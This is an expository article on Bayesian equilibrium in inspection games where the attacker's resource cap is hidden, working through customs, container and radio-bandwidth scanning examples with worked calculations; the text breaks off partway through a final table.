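# Bayesian equilibrium in security inspection games where the attacker's resource cap is private information

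## The inspection problem and what is hidden from the defender

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which a defender checks whether an attacker obeys a rule, and the attacker gains by breaking it undetected. The players may be an arms-control agency and a treaty state, a tax office and a taxpayer, or a customs officer and a smuggler. The defender cannot check everything because checks cost money or are in short supply, and the attacker knows this. In some inspection games, the attacker also has a cap on how much of a resource, such as contraband, radio bandwidth or a budget, it can use. The attacker knows its own cap, but the defender knows only how probable each possible cap is. The problem is to determine how much or where the defender should inspect, and whether not knowing the cap changes the answer.

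### Why predictable inspection fails

In the smallest inspection game, each side has two actions. The table shows the numbers that Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013) use for this game in *Inspection and crime prevention*, with a smuggler and a customs officer as the players. Each cell lists the smuggler's payoff first and the officer's second. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, and each player tries to maximize its expected payoff.

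| | Officer inspects | Officer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggler ships contraband | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Smuggler stays legal | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

A pure strategy is a definite choice of one action. No pair of pure strategies is stable here. If the officer never inspects, the smuggler ships, so the officer wants to inspect. If the officer always inspects, the smuggler stays legal, so the officer wants to stop wasting money on inspections. The players need mixed strategies to reach a stable outcome, which means choosing among actions at random with set probabilities. Even a smuggler who knows the officer's probabilities cannot tell whether there will be an inspection on a given night.

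If the officer inspects with probability x, shipping earns the smuggler −x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 3x on average, and staying legal earns 0. These payoffs are equal at x = 2/3. If the smuggler ships with probability y, inspecting earns the officer y − (1 − y) = 2y − 1 on average, and not inspecting earns −2y. These are equal at y = 1/4. At these probabilities, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The officer still loses half a unit on average, so equilibrium does not guarantee the defender a good result.

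Kolokoltsov and colleagues also solve a general version. Let l be the profit from an undetected violation, f the fine, c the cost of an inspection, and λ the probability that an inspection catches a violator. The officer then inspects with probability l/(λ(l + f)), and the smuggler ships with probability c/(λ(l + f)). This holds if the officer would inspect a smuggler who was sure to ship, and the smuggler would not ship if inspection were sure. The officer's probability depends on the smuggler's stakes and not on the cost of inspecting, because it must leave the smuggler indifferent between shipping and not shipping.

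Suppose the fine is 300, an inspection catches a violator half the time, and an inspection costs 20. If the contraband is worth 100, the officer should inspect with probability 100/200, or one half. If it is worth 200, the probability should be 200/250, or four fifths. An officer who does not know whether the smuggler's load is worth 100 or 200 therefore has no obvious rate to choose.

A bigger load often raises the attacker's risk as well as its profit, although in the preceding calculation the risk does not rise with the load. In *Optimal cheating and inspection strategies under a chemical weapons treaty*, the inspected party chooses how much to cheat, and more cheating raises both the gain if the inspector misses it and the chance that an inspection finds it. An attacker in that position may prefer a moderate violation to the largest one it could manage.

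### From test bans to smugglers

The study of inspection games began with arms control. In the RAND Corporation memorandum *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line under a limit on military production or seismic tremors under a nuclear test ban. The inspector has to spread these examinations over a longer series, and the other side may time a violation accordingly.

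Ferguson and Melolidakis's *On the Inspection Game* retells Dresher's problem with a customs inspector and a smuggler. Their game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins the other loses. The game in the table is not zero-sum, because an officer who inspects a law-abiding traveller loses 1 while the traveller loses nothing. The smuggler in Ferguson and Melolidakis's game knows how many inspections remain and learns of each one as it happens.

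In a game with two nights, the officer has one patrol and the smuggler may cross once or not at all. The officer earns 1 for a capture, 0 if the smuggler crosses on an unpatrolled night, and 1/2 if the smuggler never crosses. If the patrol is fixed in advance for either night, the smuggler crosses on the other and the officer earns 0. The officer's best mixed strategy is to patrol on the first night with probability 1/3. This earns 1/3 on average against a smuggler who crosses on the first night. If the smuggler waits, there is a 1/3 chance that the patrol has been used, in which case he crosses freely on the second night and the officer earns 0. There is a 2/3 chance that the officer still has the patrol, which is worth 1/2 because the smuggler can see that it is unused and does not cross. The average is again 1/3.

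Treaty verification drove the next decades of work. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) distinguishes a test-ban phase from about 1961 to 1968, a phase that followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and brought in the statistics of nuclear material accounting, and a phase from 1985 shaped by wider agreements such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. A second branch continued to study smuggling. *A Smuggling Game with the Secrecy of Smuggler's Information* (Hohzaki, 2012) traces this branch from a 1976 model by Thomas and Nisgav through later games in which patrol boats may fail to capture smugglers and smugglers may cross more than once. *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, also surveys applications to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

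According to Hohzaki, nearly all smuggling models before 2012 assumed that the attacker's characteristics were known. This is a strange assumption because smugglers rely on secrecy, while customs services work largely in the open.

### Types drawn from a known prior

The tool for dropping that assumption came from the economist John Harsanyi. He was also a consultant to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1966 to 1968, according to the encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John Charles*.

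The obstacle was an infinite regress. If the officer does not know the smuggler's capacity, the officer's choice depends on a belief about it, the smuggler's choice depends on a belief about that belief, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, replaced this regress with a lottery. Before play begins, chance draws each player's unknown characteristics from a probability distribution, called the prior, that all the players know. Each player learns only its own characteristics, which Harsanyi called its type. The result is an ordinary game with a chance move at the start, and the usual methods apply to it.

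The customs officer's prior might put probability 0.7 on a smuggler with a small boat and 0.3 on one with a large boat. The officer cannot see which boat is coming, so the officer picks a single strategy. The smuggler's strategy has one entry for each type, including the type not drawn, because the officer must account for both. The two strategies form a Bayesian equilibrium when the officer's strategy is a best response to the smuggler's, given the prior, and each entry in the smuggler's strategy is a best response to the officer's.

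Harsanyi offered a second interpretation that suits inspection well. The opponent is drawn at random from a population of individuals with different traits, rather than being one individual whose traits are drawn by lottery. This is almost literally true for a port that faces hundreds of smugglers a year. When a treaty inspector faces a single state, however, the prior only describes the inspector's beliefs. Both interpretations require the attacker to know the defender's prior, which is a strong assumption.

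### What a hidden cap changes

A type can represent different kinds of private information. One is the attacker's payoffs. In *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, Weissenberger (1991) models two treaty partners, Blue and Red, where Blue prefers to comply but does not know whether Red would comply without inspection. The attacker's position or intended target can also be private, as in some search games, a related class of games in which a searcher hunts for an evader. Hohzaki's *A Search Game with Incomplete Information on Detective Capability of Searcher* instead makes the quality of the searcher's sensors private, and cites companion games in which the evader's starting position or energy is private.

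Energy is close to the private information that matters here, the attacker's resource cap. Payoffs and targets determine what an attacker wants to do and where, while the cap determines what it can do. For example, a smuggler with room for two kilograms cannot ship five, even at a high price.

Harsanyi gave a military example in which one side does not know how many firearms the other has. If a strategy means "fire half of your guns", that side knows the enemy's options and is uncertain only about the resulting damage, but if it means "fire five hundred guns", the side does not know whether the enemy has that option. Harsanyi showed that this second kind of uncertainty reduces to uncertainty about payoffs if the impossible action stays on the list with a payoff so low that the player would never choose it. The general theory therefore covers a private cap, which differs from private payoffs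 in structure.

The nested structure of caps is still useful. An attacker with a high cap can do everything an attacker with a low cap can do, and more. Suppose that, at the current rate of inspection, profit rises steadily with shipment size up to six kilograms, the most profitable shipment. A smuggler with room for two kilograms ships two. Smugglers with room for ten and for twenty both ship six, so the officer gains nothing by telling them apart. If the officer inspects less and profit now rises up to fifteen kilograms, the smuggler with room for ten ships ten and the one with room for twenty ships fifteen. Which differences between types matter therefore depends on what the defender does.

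In Hohzaki's 2012 game, the defender's policy depends on its belief about the smuggler's hidden capacity. Both players know how many smuggling chances there were at the start, but Customs does not see which ones the smuggler has used, so the number left becomes the smuggler's type. Suppose two nights and one patrol remain, and the smuggler has either one or two chances left. Customs gets a payoff of 2 for a capture and −1 for a successful shipment. When patrol and smuggler meet, the smuggler is caught with probability 0.5 and gets through with probability 0.3; otherwise nothing happens. With these values, Hohzaki's formulas give a first-night patrol probability of 10/27 (about 0.37) if Customs thinks one chance is much more likely than two. The patrol probability jumps to 5/11 (about 0.45) once Customs believes the probability of two chances is above 5/11. A smuggler with two chances has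 less to fear from a patrol on the first night, because a smuggler who escapes it can ship again on the second night, when no patrol is left.

The jump depends on patrols sometimes failing. If every meeting ends in capture, and a capture is worth α to Customs, the same formulas give 1/(α + 2) for either type, and the belief no longer matters. This agrees with a broader result in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016), where the attacker may violate up to some number of times, with a different reward for each success. An inspection that coincides with a violation always detects it and ends the game. If the penalty is proportional to the reward at stake, the inspector's equilibrium probabilities depend only on how many periods and inspections remain, so an inspector who knows neither the number of intended violations nor their rewards can play exactly as well as one who knows both.

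### Ceilings and loads, levels and locations

So far the cap has been an upper limit that the attacker need not reach, but some attackers carry a fixed load and must place all of it. The smuggling literature covers both cases. *An Inspection Game with Smuggler's Decision on the Amount of Contraband* (Hohzaki, 2011) lets the smuggler ship any amount until the supply runs out, and *A single-shot game of multi-period inspection* (Hohzaki and Maehara, 2010) allows both players to discard opportunities. In *A Compulsory Smuggling Model of Inspection Game Taking Account of Fulfillment Probabilities* (Hohzaki, 2006), the smuggler must use every opportunity.

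In Ferguson and Melolidakis's model, the cost of legal disposal determines whether inspection can deter a firm from dumping toxic waste. The firm has several truckloads of waste. Dumping a truckload in the river costs it 1 if the inspector is watching that day and nothing otherwise, while legal disposal costs q. When q is below 1, inspection can push the firm towards legal disposal. When q equals 1, legal disposal costs as much as certain capture, so the firm may as well take its chances with every load.

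A simple game by Ruckle illustrates the fixed load. The inspector picks k days out of n, the opponent picks ℓ days on which to act, and the payoff is the number of days on which they coincide. Both do best to choose their days uniformly at random, which gives kℓ/n expected captures. With two inspections in ten days, that means 0.2 captures against one act and 0.6 against three. The inspector's best strategy is the same for every ℓ, so hiding ℓ does not reduce the expected number of captures.

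A smuggler's load can be random without being hidden from the defender. In *Customs vs. Smuggler Game with a Random Amount of Cargo*, Sakaguchi (2003) draws each night's cargo at random and has an informant tell Customs the amount. Customs can then fit its patrol to the cargo, which a defender cannot do when the attacker's cap is private.

The defender's decision also takes two forms. A defender may choose an inspection level, such as the share of containers to open or the width of a radio band to scan for intruders, or it may have a fixed capacity and choose where to use it, such as which of two containers to open. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2004) combines both decisions in a model with one inspector and two states. It characterises how much effort is enough to deter violations, and then how to divide it. If each extra unit of effort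 spent on a state raises the detection probability by more than the unit before, the inspector should put all the effort on one state, chosen at random. If returns diminish, the inspector should spread the effort across both states without randomising.

Random inspection is not always the right answer to a strategic opponent, even though it was in the customs game. Suppose an inspector has one unit of effort for two identical states, and effort e detects a violation with probability e². Splitting the effort evenly gives each state a detection probability of 0.25, while assigning the whole unit by coin toss gives each an average of 0.5. If the probability is √e instead, the even split gives about 0.71 and the coin toss still gives 0.5.

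The form of the cap limits what either decision can achieve. If the cap is a ceiling, a higher inspection level can lead the attacker to use less of its resource, but if the attacker must place a load in full, inspection can only catch more of the violation or change where the attacker puts it.

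## Bayesian equilibrium in a game small enough to solve by hand

A game with two containers and two possible caps is enough to show how a hidden cap affects where a defender chooses to look. Container A has room for two identical items of contraband, and container B has room for one. The defender can open only one container and finds everything in it. The attacker is either a small type, which can hide at most one item, or a large type, which can hide at most three. The prior probability is s that the attacker is small and 1 − s that the attacker is large.

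The attacker maximises the expected number of undetected items and the defender minimises it, so the game is zero-sum. The attacker faces no penalty for getting caught beyond losing the items, so it never has a reason to hide fewer than its cap allows. Each player chooses without seeing the other's choice.

The small type has three possible actions: hide nothing, hide its item in A, or hide it in B. The large type has six, because it can put zero, one or two items in A and zero or one in B. Harsanyi's device gives both types the same six actions and assigns a very low payoff to the three that are impossible for the small type.

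### What an equilibrium requires

Let x be the defender's strategy, t the attacker's type, p(t) the prior probability of that type, and y(t) the strategy that type t uses. Write D(x, y(t), t) for the defender's expected payoff against type t, and U(x, y(t), t) for that type's own expected payoff. The strategies form a Bayesian equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

- Defender: x maximises the sum over all types t of p(t) × D(x, y(t), t).
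- Attacker: for every type t separately, y(t) maximises U(x, y(t), t).

These conditions formalise the equilibrium between the officer who cannot see which boat is coming and the smuggler who can. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Analyzing Bayesian Games*, give a more general definition in which every player can have several types, so each type also averages over its opponents' types. In the container game only the attacker has private information, so it averages only over the defender's randomisation.

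The prior appears in the defender's condition but not in the attacker's. It can still affect the attacker, because the defender's choice of x may depend on it. To predict the inspection, a smuggler with one item has to consider how likely the defender thinks it is that a smuggler has three.

Harsanyi credits the economist Reinhard Selten with the idea of treating each type as a separate player. The container game then has three players: a defender, a small smuggler and a large smuggler. All three choose their strategies, and then a lottery with probabilities s and 1 − s picks the smuggler whose shipment goes ahead. The other smuggler gets nothing. Neither smuggler can affect the other's payoff directly, but each affects what the defender wants to do, and through that the other's expected payoff.

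With finitely many types and actions, this is an ordinary finite game, so Nash's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. Some inspection problems instead involve a continuous choice, such as how much bandwidth to use. Manea's *Bayesian Games* states that an equilibrium in which nobody randomises exists in that case if there are finitely many types, each player chooses from a closed and bounded range, and payoffs are continuous and concave in the player's own choice. Concave means that each extra unit of a player's action adds no more to its payoff than the unit before.

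### Planning before or after learning the cap

Under the definition, each type chooses its action after learning its cap, at what economists call the interim stage. The attacker could instead choose at the ex ante stage, before learning its cap, by picking the plan with the highest average payoff, where a plan specifies an action for each type. Both approaches give the same equilibria as long as every type has positive probability.

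Suppose the attacker is the small type with probability s = 3/4 and the defender opens A with probability 0.6. An item in A then escapes with probability 0.4 and an item in B with probability 0.6. The small type does best to hide its item in B, for an expected payoff of 0.6. The large type does best to fill both containers, for 2 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.4. The attacker's average payoff across the two types is therefore 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.8.

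If the attacker changes the small type's instruction from B to A, the first term falls by 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 and the second term stays the same. Each instruction affects only its own term, and the prior only multiplies that term by a positive number. The total is therefore highest when every instruction is best for its own type.

The argument fails if a type has probability zero. If s = 1, the large type never occurs, so a plan could have the large type leave all its items at home without lowering the average payoff. Such a plan would pass the ex ante test but fail the interim one. Manea shows that a strategy pair that passes the interim test always passes the ex ante test, but the converse requires every type to have positive probability.

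This exception matters when the cap can take any value in a range. Each exact value then has probability zero, so the ex ante test allows absurd behaviour by isolated types. Manea therefore prefers the interim definition.

Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, describes the stage before players learn their types as a metaphor, useful because equilibrium analysis works as if that stage had happened. The analysis therefore does not require a real smuggler to plan before learning how large the boat is. The metaphor can mislead when players can make binding agreements. Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* uses a cooperative game to show that it matters whether players commit themselves before or after they learn their types. This difficulty does not arise in the container game because the inspector and the smuggler make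 no binding agreements.

### Solving the game when the small type is more likely

Now let x stand for the probability that the defender opens A, and take s = 3/4.

An item in A escapes with probability 1 − x and an item in B with probability x. If x lies strictly between 0 and 1, every extra item raises the expected payoff, so the large type fills both containers and gets 2(1 − x) + x = 2 − x.

The small type gets 1 − x from hiding in A and x from hiding in B, so it chooses B if x is above 1/2, chooses A if x is below 1/2, and is indifferent if x equals 1/2. Its best payoff is the larger of x and 1 − x.

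The defender's expected loss, if both types respond in their best way, is therefore

0.75 × max(x, 1 − x) + 0.25 × (2 − x).

This loss equals 1.25 − x when x is below 1/2 and 0.5 + 0.5x when x is above 1/2. It falls until x = 1/2 and rises after that, so its minimum is 0.75, at x = 1/2. The loss is 1.25 if the defender always opens B and 1 if it always opens A. Even a modest bias toward A, x = 0.6, raises the loss to 0.8.

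The small type is indifferent at x = 1/2, so we still need to find its strategy. Let q be the probability that it hides its item in A. The defender randomises only if opening A and opening B leave the same expected number of undetected items.

- If the defender opens A, it misses whatever is in B. The small type has an item there with probability 1 − q, and the large type always has one. The expected loss is 0.75(1 − q) + 0.25.
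- If the defender opens B, it misses whatever is in A. The small type has an item there with probability q, and the large type always has two. The expected loss is 0.75q + 0.5.

These are equal when 1 − 0.75q = 0.5 + 0.75q, which gives q = 1/3.

These strategies form an equilibrium because no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Against x = 1/2, the small type gets 1/2 from A, 1/2 from B and 0 from hiding nothing, so hiding in A with probability 1/3 is a best response. The large type gets 1.5 from filling both containers. Its next-best options, two items in A alone or one item in each container, give it 1. Against q = 1/3 and a large type that fills both containers, the defender loses 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 if it opens A and 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 if it opens B, so x = 1/2 is a best response.

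No other equilibrium exists at this prior. In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium strategy must minimise the expected loss calculated above, and only x = 1/2 does so. Against x = 1/2, the large type must fill both containers, and the defender is then willing to randomise only if q = 1/3.

If the defender knew that the attacker was small, both players would choose a container by coin toss, so q would be 1/2. The possibility of a large attacker lowers q to 1/3. A large attacker puts two items in A and one in B, so if the small attacker still used A half the time, the defender would always open A, and the small attacker would do better by switching to B. In equilibrium, the small attacker therefore uses B just often enough that each container holds 0.75 items on average.

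The defender is indifferent too, since every value of x gives a loss of 0.75 against the attacker's equilibrium strategy. The coin toss still matters because the attacker would change strategy if the defender were known to favour one container. With x = 0.6, the small type would always hide in B, and the loss would rise to 0.8.

### When the defender stops randomising

For any s, the defender's expected loss against best responses is 2 − s − x when x is at most 1/2, and 2(1 − s) + (2s − 1)x when x is at least 1/2. The first expression falls as x rises, so the defender never opens A less than half the time. The second rises with x if s is above 1/2 and falls if s is below 1/2.

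When s is above 1/2, the defender therefore opens each container with probability 1/2, and the loss is 1.5 − s. The same indifference calculation as before gives q = 1 − 1/(2s). When s is below 1/2, the defender always opens A, the small type always hides in B, and the loss is 1, because either type gets one item through in B.

| s, probability of the small type | Defender opens A with probability | Small type hides in A with probability | Expected undetected items |
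|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | anything from 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The small attacker's behaviour explains the threshold. As large attackers become more common, A becomes more attractive to the defender, and the small attacker compensates by hiding in B more often. At s = 1/2 it hides in B every time, so it cannot compensate any further. Below that point, B holds one item whichever type is present, while A holds 2(1 − s) items on average, which is more than one, so the defender has no reason to open B.

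McCann and Dahan's *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources* gives a procedure for games with many containers. With capacities of two and one, the procedure produces the same threshold. Their adversary has to place everything it has, but this makes no difference here because filling up to the cap is always a best response.

The table also shows that, except at s = 1/2, the defender's best policy is one of the two it would use against a known type, rather than a blend of them. Which one is best depends on the prior. Against a small attacker the defender would toss a coin, and against a large one it would always open A. Weighting these policies by the prior at s = 3/4 gives a probability of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625 of opening A, and a loss of about 0.81, compared with 0.75 for the coin toss.

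The container game has no ex post equilibrium, which Brown University's *Bayesian Games* (2025) defines as one where each player's strategy remains a best response whatever the types turn out to be. The defender therefore cannot avoid using the prior by finding a strategy that is right against both types. If there is any chance that the defender opens B, the large type puts two items in A, and the defender's best response to that type is always to open A. But if the defender always opens A, the small type hides in B, and the best response to that type is to open B. A defender who distrusts the prior can still limit the loss to 1 by always opening A, whatever s is.

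### The value of the game and the linear program

At s = 3/4, the defender can hold the expected number of undetected items to 0.75 or less by tossing a coin, whatever the attacker does. The attacker's equilibrium plan keeps that number at 0.75 or more against any defender strategy. These two strategies form a saddle point of the zero-sum game, a pair from which neither player gains by deviating. The payoff at this point, 0.75 undetected items, is the value of the game.

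Every finite zero-sum game with private types has a value, and a linear program can find it. A linear program minimises or maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities, and standard software solves it quickly. Here, each type t has an unknown w(t), which stands for the best payoff that type can get, and a probability p(t). The defender chooses its strategy to minimise the sum of p(t) × w(t), with w(t) at least as large as type t's payoff from each of its actions.

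In the container game, w(1) belongs to the type with a cap of one and w(3) to the type with a cap of three. After removing inequalities that never matter, the defender's program is:

- Minimise s × w(1) + (1 − s) × w(3).
- Subject to w(1) ≥ 1 − x, w(1) ≥ x, w(3) ≥ 2 − x, and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.

The attacker has a matching program, known as the dual. Let a be the probability that the attacker is small and hides in A, and b the probability that it is small and hides in B, so that a + b = s. The large type fills both containers. The attacker maximises v, the number of undetected items it can guarantee, subject to

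- v ≤ b + (1 − s), the expected loss if the defender opens A;
- v ≤ a + 2(1 − s), the expected loss if the defender opens B.

Adding the two inequalities gives 2v ≤ 3 − 2s, so v ≤ 1.5 − s. The first inequality also gives v ≤ 1, because b is at most s. When s is at least 1/2, the attacker reaches 1.5 − s by setting b = 1/2 and a = s − 1/2. When s is smaller, it reaches 1 by setting b = s. These values match those from the defender's program, so the attacker can guarantee as much as the defender can be forced to concede. Neither can improve on its solution, so the two solutions together form a Bayesian equilibrium.

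Ponssard (1974), in *A Note on the L-P Formulation of Zero-Sum Sequential Games*, showed that the two players' strategies appear as the unknowns of paired programs of this kind. Ponssard and Sorin, in *The LP Formulation of Finite Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information*, extended this to the general case, in which both players may have private types drawn independently. They replaced each type's action probabilities with joint probabilities of type and action, like a and b above, so the prior no longer multiplies the unknowns in the inequalities.

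The change also shows how the solution responds to the prior. In the defender's linear program, s appears only in the quantity to be minimised, so the set of permitted choices has the same corners for every s. A linear program always has a solution at a corner. A small change in s usually leaves the same corner optimal, but at some threshold another corner becomes optimal. The defender's policy therefore stays at 1/2 for every s above 1/2 and jumps to 1 when s falls below 1/2. Ponssard and Sorin proved the general result that the range of priors divides into finitely many regions, and within each region a player can keep the same optimal strategy as the prior over the opponent's types varies. The informed player's strategy usually varies with the prior, as the small type's does in the table.

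They also showed that the value is concave in the prior over the maximising player's types. In the container game, the graph of the value against s never dips below a line segment joining two of its points, because the expected loss for any fixed x is a straight-line function of s, and the value is the lowest of these lines at each s. If the defender knew the cap, the loss would be 1 against the large type and 0.5 against the small one, which averages 0.625 when s = 3/4. The actual value is 0.75, so learning the cap would save the defender 0.125 items on average.

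A linear program can also solve some security games whose payoffs do not sum to zero. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) studies an operator who protects an industrial control system with an alarm. A low alarm threshold causes false alarms, and a high one lets damaging attacks go unnoticed. The operator has a prior over the attacker's possible goals and draws the threshold at random from a fixed list. The operator's cost includes false alarms, which do not benefit the attacker, but a linear program still yields the equilibrium probabilities.

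The size of the program is the main practical limit. The container game needs at most nine inequalities for the attacker's actions, three for the small type and six for the large. An attacker placing ten items in twenty containers that hold one item each has 184,756 possible placements. McCann and Dahan report that the direct program becomes hard to solve even for very small instances of their game, so they developed special algorithms for it.

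### Why it does not matter which equilibrium the attacker has in mind

A game can have several equilibria, and the players then have to settle on the same one. Suppose two boats meet in a channel. They pass safely if both skippers keep to their own right or both keep to their own left. Each arrangement is an equilibrium, but the boats collide if one skipper keeps right and the other keeps left.

Zero-sum games do not have this problem, because their equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. Suppose a game has two equilibria, one in which the defender plays x1 and the attacker y1, and another in which they play x2 and y2. Let L(x, y) be the defender's expected loss. In each equilibrium the defender cannot lower the loss alone and the attacker cannot raise it alone, so

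L(x1, y1) ≤ L(x2, y1) ≤ L(x2, y2) ≤ L(x1, y2) ≤ L(x1, y1).

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all the losses in it are equal. Therefore x1 with y2 is also an equilibrium. If the attacker switches from y2, the loss stays at or below L(x1, y1), because x1 guarantees that. If the defender switches from x1, the loss stays at or above L(x2, y2), because y2 guarantees that. The same reasoning applies to x2 with y1. In a game with private types, y1 and y2 are complete plans with one instruction for each type.

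The container game has several equilibria when s is 1/2 or less. At s = 1/2, the attacker has only one equilibrium plan, while the defender can open A with any probability from 1/2 to 1. The expected loss is 1 for every such probability.

At s = 1/4 the defender must always open A, but the large attacker has some freedom. Items in A never get through, so it loses nothing by leaving some of them out, but it must put at least 4/3 items there on average to keep the defender at A. It could, for example, put two items there with probability 2/3 and none otherwise. If it put only one item in A, opening B would leave 0.75 items undetected on average, and the defender would prefer that to the loss of 1 from opening A. The items in A are decoys that protect the one in B. The defender does not need to know how many decoys the attacker uses, because always opening A is its equilibrium strategy against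 every plan that meets the 4/3 minimum.

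## How much to inspect when the attacker's cap is unknown

The defender in the container game had to decide where to use a single inspection, but other defenders can buy more inspection and have to decide how much is worth the money. *Optimal Scanning Bandwidth Strategy Incorporating Uncertainty about Adversary's Characteristics* (Garnaev and Trappe, 2014) studies this decision for the owner of a band of radio frequencies, who scans part of the band for unauthorised users. A wider scan catches more intruders but costs more. An intruder who occupies more bandwidth gains more if undetected, but is easier to detect. The intruder's radio can cover only a limited width of the band, and the defender does not know the limit.

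### Choices and payoffs

Let the whole band have width 1. The defender chooses a scan width x between a minimum a and a maximum b. An attacker with cap c chooses a bandwidth y between a and c. No cap exceeds b, which is below 1/2. Each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. Both know the prior density q(c) over caps and the model's other parameters.

If the defender scans a fraction x of the band and the attacker uses a fraction y, the defender detects the attacker with probability x + y. This sum approximates the result of a separate game about where in the band each player operates. For example, if the defender scans a tenth of the band and the attacker uses a fifth, the detection probability is 0.3.

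An undetected attacker earns U per unit of bandwidth and does damage V per unit to the defender. A detected attacker earns nothing, does no damage and pays the defender a fine F, which is the same for large and small intrusions. Whatever happens, the attacker pays C_I per unit of bandwidth and the defender pays C_S per unit of scan width. The expected payoffs are:

- Attacker: U × y × (1 − x − y) − F × (x + y) − C_I × y.
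- Defender: F × (x + y) − V × y × (1 − x − y) − C_S × x.

Suppose U = V = 1, F = 0.25, C_I = 0.1 and C_S = 0.4. With x = 0.1 and y = 0.2, the attacker's expected payoff is 0.14 − 0.075 − 0.02 = 0.045, and the defender's is 0.075 − 0.14 − 0.04 = −0.105. The payoffs add up to −0.06 because the players spend 0.06 on transmitting and scanning, so the game is not zero-sum.

The defender chooses x to maximise its average payoff over the prior, and an attacker with cap c uses an amount y(c).

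A private cap makes this game slightly unusual because classic Bayesian games give a player the same range of actions whatever its type, as Tao and Xu (2024) point out in *Generalized Bayesian Nash Equilibrium with Continuous Type and Action Spaces*. They credit Ewerhart and Quartieri's *Unique equilibrium in contests with incomplete information* with the first analysis of a contest in which each type has its own budget limit. In the bandwidth game, the type sets only the upper end of the attacker's range, so the attacker's problem stays simple.

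### How much bandwidth each attacker uses

Suppose an attacker that uses y considers using a little more. Each extra unit brings in U × (1 − x − y) on average, but it also raises the detection probability by one unit. That puts the existing reward U × y at risk and adds F to the expected fine. The extra unit also costs C_I. The net gain per unit is therefore

U × (1 − x − 2y) − F − C_I.

This gain shrinks as y grows and reaches zero at

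L(x) = (T − x)/2, where T = (U − F − C_I)/U.

The attacker's payoff rises with the resources it uses up to L(x) and falls beyond that, so its best response is to use L(x) if its cap allows and its full cap otherwise. If L(x) is below the minimum a, every attacker uses a.

With the numbers above, T = 0.65. If the defender scans 0.1 of the band, L(0.1) = 0.275. An attacker with a cap of 0.3 stops at 0.275, where it earns 0.0506, because using its full cap would earn 0.0500. An attacker with a cap of 0.2 can't reach 0.275, so it uses its full cap and earns 0.045.

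As long as L(x) is above a, attackers with caps below L(x) use everything they have, and all others use L(x), however large their caps are. If the defender widens the scan from 0.1 to 0.2, L(x) falls from 0.275 to 0.225. An attacker with a cap of 0.3 then uses 0.05 less, while an attacker with a cap of 0.05 still uses its full cap. The wider scan raises the small attacker's detection probability by 0.1 but the large attacker's by only 0.05, because its lower use offsets half of the increase.

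### When a wider scan pays for itself

An extra unit of scan width adds one unit to the detection probability of every type of attacker. Against an attacker that uses y, the defender gains F in expected fines and avoids V × y in expected damage, at a cost of C_S. Averaged over the prior, the net benefit per unit is

F + V × (mean use) − C_S,

where mean use is the average of y(c) over all caps. This is positive when mean use exceeds R = (C_S − F)/V. The defender's best response is then:

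- scan the maximum b if mean use is above R;
- scan the minimum a if mean use is below R;
- scan any width from a to b if mean use equals R.

The defender scans either the maximum width or nothing, because each extra unit of width adds the same net benefit. In the example, R = 0.15, so scanning is worthwhile if attackers use more than 15% of the band on average. If the fine exceeds the cost of scanning, R is negative and the defender always scans the maximum width.

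The defender's choice depends on the attackers' mean use but not on how their use is spread around the mean. Suppose that all attackers use 0.15, or that half use 0.05 and half use 0.25. The defender has the same incentive to scan in both cases, but at a scan width of 0.2 the expected damage is 0.0975 in the first case and 0.0875 in the second, because the defender is more likely to catch heavy users.

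### The equilibrium theorem

Let Y(x) be the mean use when every type of attacker responds in its best way to x. Y(x) never rises as x rises, because no attacker responds to a wider scan by using more. Garnaev and Trappe prove that the equilibrium takes one of three forms:

- If R ≤ Y(b), the defender scans b.
- If Y(b) < R < Y(a), the defender scans the width x at which Y(x) = R.
- If R ≥ Y(a), the defender scans a.

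In each case, an attacker with cap c uses L(x) if it lies between a and c. The attacker uses c if L(x) is larger than c, and a if L(x) is smaller than a.

When R ≤ Y(b), attackers use so much bandwidth, even against the widest scan, that scanning is still worth its cost, so the defender scans as widely as it technically can. When R ≥ Y(a), attackers use so little bandwidth, even against the narrowest scan, that scanning is not worth its cost. They may use little because their caps are low, or because their own costs and fines discourage them from using more.

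When R lies between Y(b) and Y(a), neither the widest scan nor the narrowest is stable. Attackers use too little against the widest scan to justify it, and so much against the narrowest that the defender would want to scan more. Y changes continuously with x, so it equals R at some width in between. The defender is then indifferent among all widths, but only this width induces attackers to use exactly R on average.

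In this middle case, the attackers' mean resource use depends only on the defender's scanning cost, the fine and the damage. The attackers' rewards and the prior over caps determine how widely the defender must scan to hold them to that average. As in the customs game, each side's behaviour depends mainly on the other side's payoffs.

### A worked example

Garnaev and Trappe illustrate the model with a = 0.01 and b = 0.3, the rewards, damage and costs used above, and caps spread uniformly between 0.039 and 0.3. They vary the fine, but the calculation below uses 0.25, so T = 0.65 and R = 0.15 as before.

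| Scan width x | Preferred use L(x) | Attackers who use their full cap | Mean use Y(x) | Defender's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
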